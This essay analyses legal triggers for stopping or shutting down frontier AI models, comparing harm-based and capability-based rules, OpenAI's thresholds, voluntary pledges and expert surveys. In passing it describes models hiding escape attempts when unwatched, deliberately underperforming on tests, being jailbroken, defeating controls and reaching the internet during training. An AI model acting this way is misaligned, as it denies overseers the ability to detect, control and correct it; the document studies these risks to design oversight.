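Proof is also harder to get if models learn to hide their escape attempts. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers could reduce reported escapes by making a model stop trying to escape, or by teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Officials would see fewer reports either way. A trigger that relies on past incidents might therefore be least likely to fire against the models that best hide their attempts.

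### Could a small disaster prevent a large one?

Some people hope that a limited accident will bring action before a catastrophe. According to Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne go further. They argue that preventing small accidents could increase existential risk, because people who never see AI do harm won't support a ban on dangerous research. In their view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win that support.

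Sterri and Skjelbred reply that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come, and might not be necessary. They also doubt it would work. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a technical fault they had fixed, while a near-extinction might leave too little time to act. There might be no useful warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility if they then cited it to argue for a ban.

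The hope of stopping in time depends on people responding to warnings, as a simple model shows. If accidents large enough to serve as warnings are five times as frequent as unrecoverable catastrophes, and both arrive at random, the chance that a warning comes first is 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 83%. If only half of the warnings lead to effective action, the chance that one of those comes first is 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1), or about 71%. That leaves a 29% chance that catastrophe comes before any effective action, even if governments respond instantly to the warnings they heed. If dangerous systems hide until they are powerful, warnings will be rarer than the model assumes, and catastrophe will be more likely to come first.

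The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, yet it led to bills in Congress and to a call for a slowdown from the head of a leading company. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of US adults wanted development paused. So an incident can change the debate without killing anyone. But by late November, Congress had passed none of the three proposals for a power to stop a model.

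Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using anger about lost jobs instead. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a fixable fault, and labour unions could organise across borders. But their strategy would mean allowing serious harm, or even hastening it. They call it ethically dubious and accept that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. The anger might also come too late, since a model can be dangerous before employers have widely adopted it.

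A better use of the idea is to prepare for accidents without wanting them. If a legal power to stop a model already existed, a small accident could lead to action within days rather than after months of debate. This wouldn't help if no warning came, so it can't replace a trigger based on test evidence.

### False alarms and misuse

A trigger that fires early will sometimes fire wrongly. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 models pose a catastrophic risk, and an evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Some false alarms are worth accepting if the danger is great enough. But a flag should normally lead to a second, independent test before a long shutdown, with a brief restriction in the meantime if the danger seems urgent.

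A government can also raise a false alarm on purpose. Klaassen and Frazier warn that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The June order against Anthropic shows why these questions matter. According to a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* criticizes the lack of a published text or policy to examine.

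In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi reads the weaker powers in the AEGIS draft as a sign that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that can't enforce rules on anyone. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who offers a more sympathetic explanation. Bullock says emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. Both explanations could be true, because a rule that protects Anthropic from retaliation also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model.

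Courts provide some protection, but how much depends on the wording of the law. After Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. According to a commentary on LawAI's site, the statute concerns the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court in Washington saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it upheld the exclusion because it read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover an openly stated restriction. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. In a separate case, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

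The Kill Switch Act's clause about unintended goals could be read too broadly in the same way. According to CNA, AEGIS would send its cases to a federal trial court in Washington. Appeals from there go to the same appeals court. So requiring a judge's approval may not be enough if the law is vague.

An off switch can also fail when it is needed. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a science-fiction scene in which an AI has locked its controllers out of their own servers. A company in that position couldn't obey an order to shut the system down. An attacker might also try to seize a remote shutdown control to cut off everyone who relies on the model. Developers therefore need to secure the control and rehearse its use.

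### The cost to people who depend on the model

The June order cut off all of Anthropic's customers from the two models because the company couldn't check which of them were foreign. The cutoff lasted 19 days, according to the dates in The News International. No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist. If a million customers had each lost $100 a day, the order would have cost them $1.9 billion, nearly twice the damage that AEGIS requires before the government can act. The order would still have been worthwhile if it had prevented a large enough disaster, but officials should have to count this cost.

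A stop order wouldn't harm all customers equally. A programmer could switch to another company's model in an afternoon, but a hospital that had built a model into its patient records might need weeks of testing to replace it safely. Patients may die as a result without anyone attributing their deaths to the order.

A law could reduce the disruption from a stop without making the stop much slower. It could allow partial restrictions, as both House bills do, and require developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. Hospitals and emergency services could get extra time to switch, unless the danger came from their own use of the model. The government could also compensate customers if a court later found that an order had no good basis. This would give officials a reason to check their evidence, but the risk of a huge payout might also make them hesitate when the danger was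 real.

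## Would a capability-based trigger work better?

Under a capability-based trigger, a developer whose model can do a specified dangerous thing must have stated safeguards in place or stop work on the model.

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says his organisation, METR, first formulated the approach for AI companies in early 2023. He argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off have no reason to object, since if they are right the rule will never require anything. That is true only if the tests are accurate, because a false alarm would still delay the developer and cost it money.

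### From a dangerous capability to a stop

Karnofsky explains how to choose the capabilities, which he calls "tripwires", in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, would need safeguards that are hard to build, and have a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion in damage or a smaller chance of causing over $100 billion. Fraud doesn't qualify, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents. His six candidates are helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, improving a state's weapons programme, making persuasion much cheaper, strengthening a state's hackers, finding software flaws much faster, and automating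 AI research.

For the novice with a weapon, the rule would work as follows:

1. **Name the capability.** The model can advise someone with a college education, some time and money, but no relevant expertise, as well as a human expert could. With that advice, the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. **Choose the test.** Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. Novices would try to complete laboratory tasks as difficult as making the weapon, but with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people. A second group would try without the model.
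3. **Fix the safeguards.** Users must be reliably unable to get this help from the model, and thieves must be unable to steal its weights.
4. **Stop if the safeguards are missing.** The developer delays release, and if necessary further development, until they are ready.

The second step needs a number for "a substantial chance", and that number affects how large the test has to be. Testers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the novices' success rate from 5% to 20%, and about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier had about 75 people in each group.

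Such a trial can take months, so developers mostly use quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory work. A model that fails these would almost certainly fail the full test, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice, so a pass shows only that a harder test is needed. If a model passes the limit eval too, Karnofsky would assume it may well have the capability, because there is no practical way left to show otherwise.

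Developers are running out of tests that their models fail. Painter warned in February 2025 that it was becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In one METR test of AI research skills, models did about as well as human experts in their first two hours on tasks designed to take eight. Once a model passes every test, its developer has to show that the safeguards work.

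### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. The company can't release a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must have such safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction.

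On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This is how a capability-based trigger should work, because OpenAI acted while still uncertain and before any customer had the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These are close to limit evals because the targets were real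 software rather than exercises.

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, but only some of these decisions were about capability:

| Date in 2026 | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | The attack on Hugging Face and early results from Astra | Paused one kind of training on models meant for release for two weeks, and held its largest run until 28 August |
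| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules |
| 1–3 September | It concluded that Astra was Critical | Released Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved the planned release |
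| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical | Released both to paying subscribers |

The 11-day figure comes from ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), and the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In November, OpenAI said only that it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI did not break its rule, because its framework allows the sale of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were adequate. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once.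 The real odds are probably lower, since OpenAI also uses filters and watches suspicious accounts, but outsiders can't calculate them from the published figures.

The safeguards were also burdensome, which is evidence that OpenAI took the threshold seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

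By November, OpenAI was selling Critical models as ordinary products. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that Sol costs a quarter as much to use. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the cheaper option for everyday programming and writing. The rule has succeeded if the safeguards work, but if they don't, many people now have access to the danger the threshold was meant to contain.

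OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have prevented the year's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, and it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so no model that took part in the attack had the rating that requires safeguards during development. The two firmest decisions in September were also responses to models' behavior rather than their capabilities. A trigger based only on capability would miss a moderately capable model that behaves badly.

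OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, and by November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from there to customers.

### Why voluntary pledges weaken

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic announced a voluntary six-week training delay in November, but this does not restore the pledge, because no threshold required it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

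Some early proposals allowed for this problem. Painter describes an "escape clause" for a company that believes the danger from other developers is already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. The company could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities, call for state intervention, and be open with its staff and the public. The reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company uses the clause because of its rivals, none will stop.

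*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored what 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%, so the scores were not low simply because the standard was impossible to meet.

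Several of the weaknesses would matter for a trigger:

- Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say.
- No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
- Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall everywhere without any company breaking its promise.

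SaferAI's assessors scored written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The scores also involve judgement and predate Anthropic's change of policy. But vague wording matters legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a framework that promises little is harder to violate. The law may therefore discourage precise promises unless it also sets a minimum standard.

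On 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive cost of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

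### What experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how much they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
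| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to use | 1.21 |
| A company should pause if it passes a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training computation | 0.28 |
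| Passing a risk threshold should automatically block release | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts moderately supported the basic rule of a capability-based trigger but were neutral on an automatic ban based on estimated risk. They didn't think capability was easy to measure, since they were about as worried about measuring it as about measuring risk.

They disagreed most about thresholds based on computing power. People outside the private sector tended to support using computation to identify which systems need further testing (average 0.79), while people in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Supporters in a separate public consultation argued that computation is easy to count and check. Critics answered that it is a poor guide to risk, and that any threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient.

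Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the decision to test a model from the decision to stop it. Officials can reasonably use computation to choose which models to examine first, because a mistake only leads to some unnecessary tests. But computation is a poor reason to stop a particular model, and the experts broadly agreed that it should not determine on its own whether a risk is unacceptable.

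The survey can't show whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Respondents also answered nearly two years before any company declared a model Critical.

### A halt before the capability exists

Some people think that waiting for a dangerous capability to appear would be too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

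Their agreement would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which the 2025 Senate bill would require testing. It would cover a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

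The proposal relies on computation because there is no model to test yet. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. Better methods could still make small training runs more powerful, so the proposal would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. To make cheating difficult, it would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.

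Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would sacrifice benefits from AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. That would make C enormous in the earlier decision rule. They would reply that e would be enormous too, because the halt would apply to everyone.

They would lift the halt once the critical problems of alignment are solved, which they think could take decades. Their reasons for thinking alignment is unsolved suggest what evidence would be needed. They point out that people can easily jailbreak current models, that models cheat and lie despite their developers' efforts, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. At a minimum, researchers would therefore have to show that determined attackers fail to jailbreak models, that models no longer cheat, even in situations they weren't trained for, and that inspectors can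 use a model's internal workings to predict how it will behave in new situations.

Even that might not persuade them, because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems powerful enough that a failure would be permanent. If they are right, success with small models can't prove that researchers have solved those problems, and any agreement to halt would forbid the larger models that could provide the proof.

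One option would be to raise the limit in small steps. Before each step, researchers would publish predictions of how the next models will behave, and outside examiners would check them, partly with planted faults. The limit could rise again only if the predictions held. People who think the hardest problems will appear suddenly would still object, since several good steps in a row wouldn't show that the next one is safe.

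### How the two kinds of trigger compare

The answers below are judgements about how each trigger would work if a government enforced it.

| Question | Realised-harm trigger | Foreseeable-risk trigger | Capability-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How early can it fire? | After people die or suffer losses | Before harm, if officials can show that it is likely | Before release, or during training if testers have access |
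| How common are false alarms? | Rare | Unknown, because nobody can check the forecasts | Common, because a capable model may never harm anyone |
| How could a developer game it? | Blame another cause, or count the losses as separate incidents | Present a low estimate of the risk | Run weak tests, or accept a suspiciously poor result |
| How clear is it in court? | Fairly clear, if the law defines an incident | Unclear | Fairly clear, if the law names the test and the passing score |
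| How much does it depend on the developer's own tests? | Little, although officials need its records | A good deal | Almost entirely, unless outsiders run the tests |

The biggest advantage of a capability-based trigger is that both sides can repeat the test. If a developer disputes a finding that its model can break into a hardened browser, somebody can run the test again in front of a judge's expert. There is no such test for a forecast that a model will kill 51 people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts haven't agreed on the best way to model AI risk, even though European rules ask companies to use "state of the art" methods. Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of an accident since the 1970s by breaking it down into smaller failures. That works when they can list the possible failures in advance, which is much harder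 for a system that people use for almost anything.

Even with a capability-based trigger, somebody has to explain why a capability is dangerous enough to justify a stop. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was weaker for hacking than for some other risks, and hacking was the first area in which OpenAI declared a model Critical. But lawmakers can argue about how dangerous each capability is once, in public, when they choose the capabilities, rather than in an emergency.

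The most serious weakness of a capability-based trigger is that it can be gamed, because developers have a reason not to look hard for danger and models can deliberately underperform on tests. The law could require developers to prove that their testing was thorough. If outside testers had too little time, or saw signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, officials would treat the capability as present until a better test ruled it out. OpenAI applied a similar standard to itself in August when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level.

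Legal certainty would depend on how the trigger is worded. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a court would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. Naming a specific test would be clearer, but tests go out of date quickly, as happened with the benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. Lawmakers could write the capability into the law and let a regulator update the test, subject to appeal.

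### A combined rule

The two kinds of trigger fail in different circumstances, so a law could use both and match the response to the evidence. The table shows one way to do this.

| Trigger | What the developer must do | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses more than a set amount of computation | Register the model and give outside testers access | Nothing to end, since work can continue |
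| Testers can't rule out a dangerous capability | Keep the model isolated and unreleased for up to 60 days | A harder test rules the capability out, or the developer proves its safeguards |
| Testers confirm the capability, and the safeguards are inadequate | Stop release and further training, with prompt review by a court | Outside testers find the safeguards adequate |
| The model defeats a control and acts outside its developer's authority | Pause that model, whatever its capability | Investigators find the cause and confirm that the repair works |
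| The model contributes to deaths or large losses | Shut down the function involved, or the whole model if necessary | The developer shows that the danger has gone |

Requiring a second test before a long stop would remove most false alarms. In the earlier example, the first test flagged 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would confirm about 8 of the dangerous ones and 2 or 3 of the safe ones, so only about one alarm in four would be false. The second test would also miss about one of the 9 dangerous models, so regulators should keep watching any model that fails the first test and passes the second.

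The fourth row would have required a pause in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had not rated any of its models Critical. It would also have covered the escape on 20 September. ITHome reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, so a short pause for one model need not be a heavy burden. The penalty for hiding such an event would have to be much worse than the pause.

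Smaller companies might struggle to comply. One told Painter it might have to move its whole team of 30 from research to security to protect its models properly. Governments could offer shared secure facilities for testing and training, which would cost public money but remove an excuse for weaker rules. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't pause or shut down the copies other people have downloaded, so officials would have to complete the second and third steps before publication.
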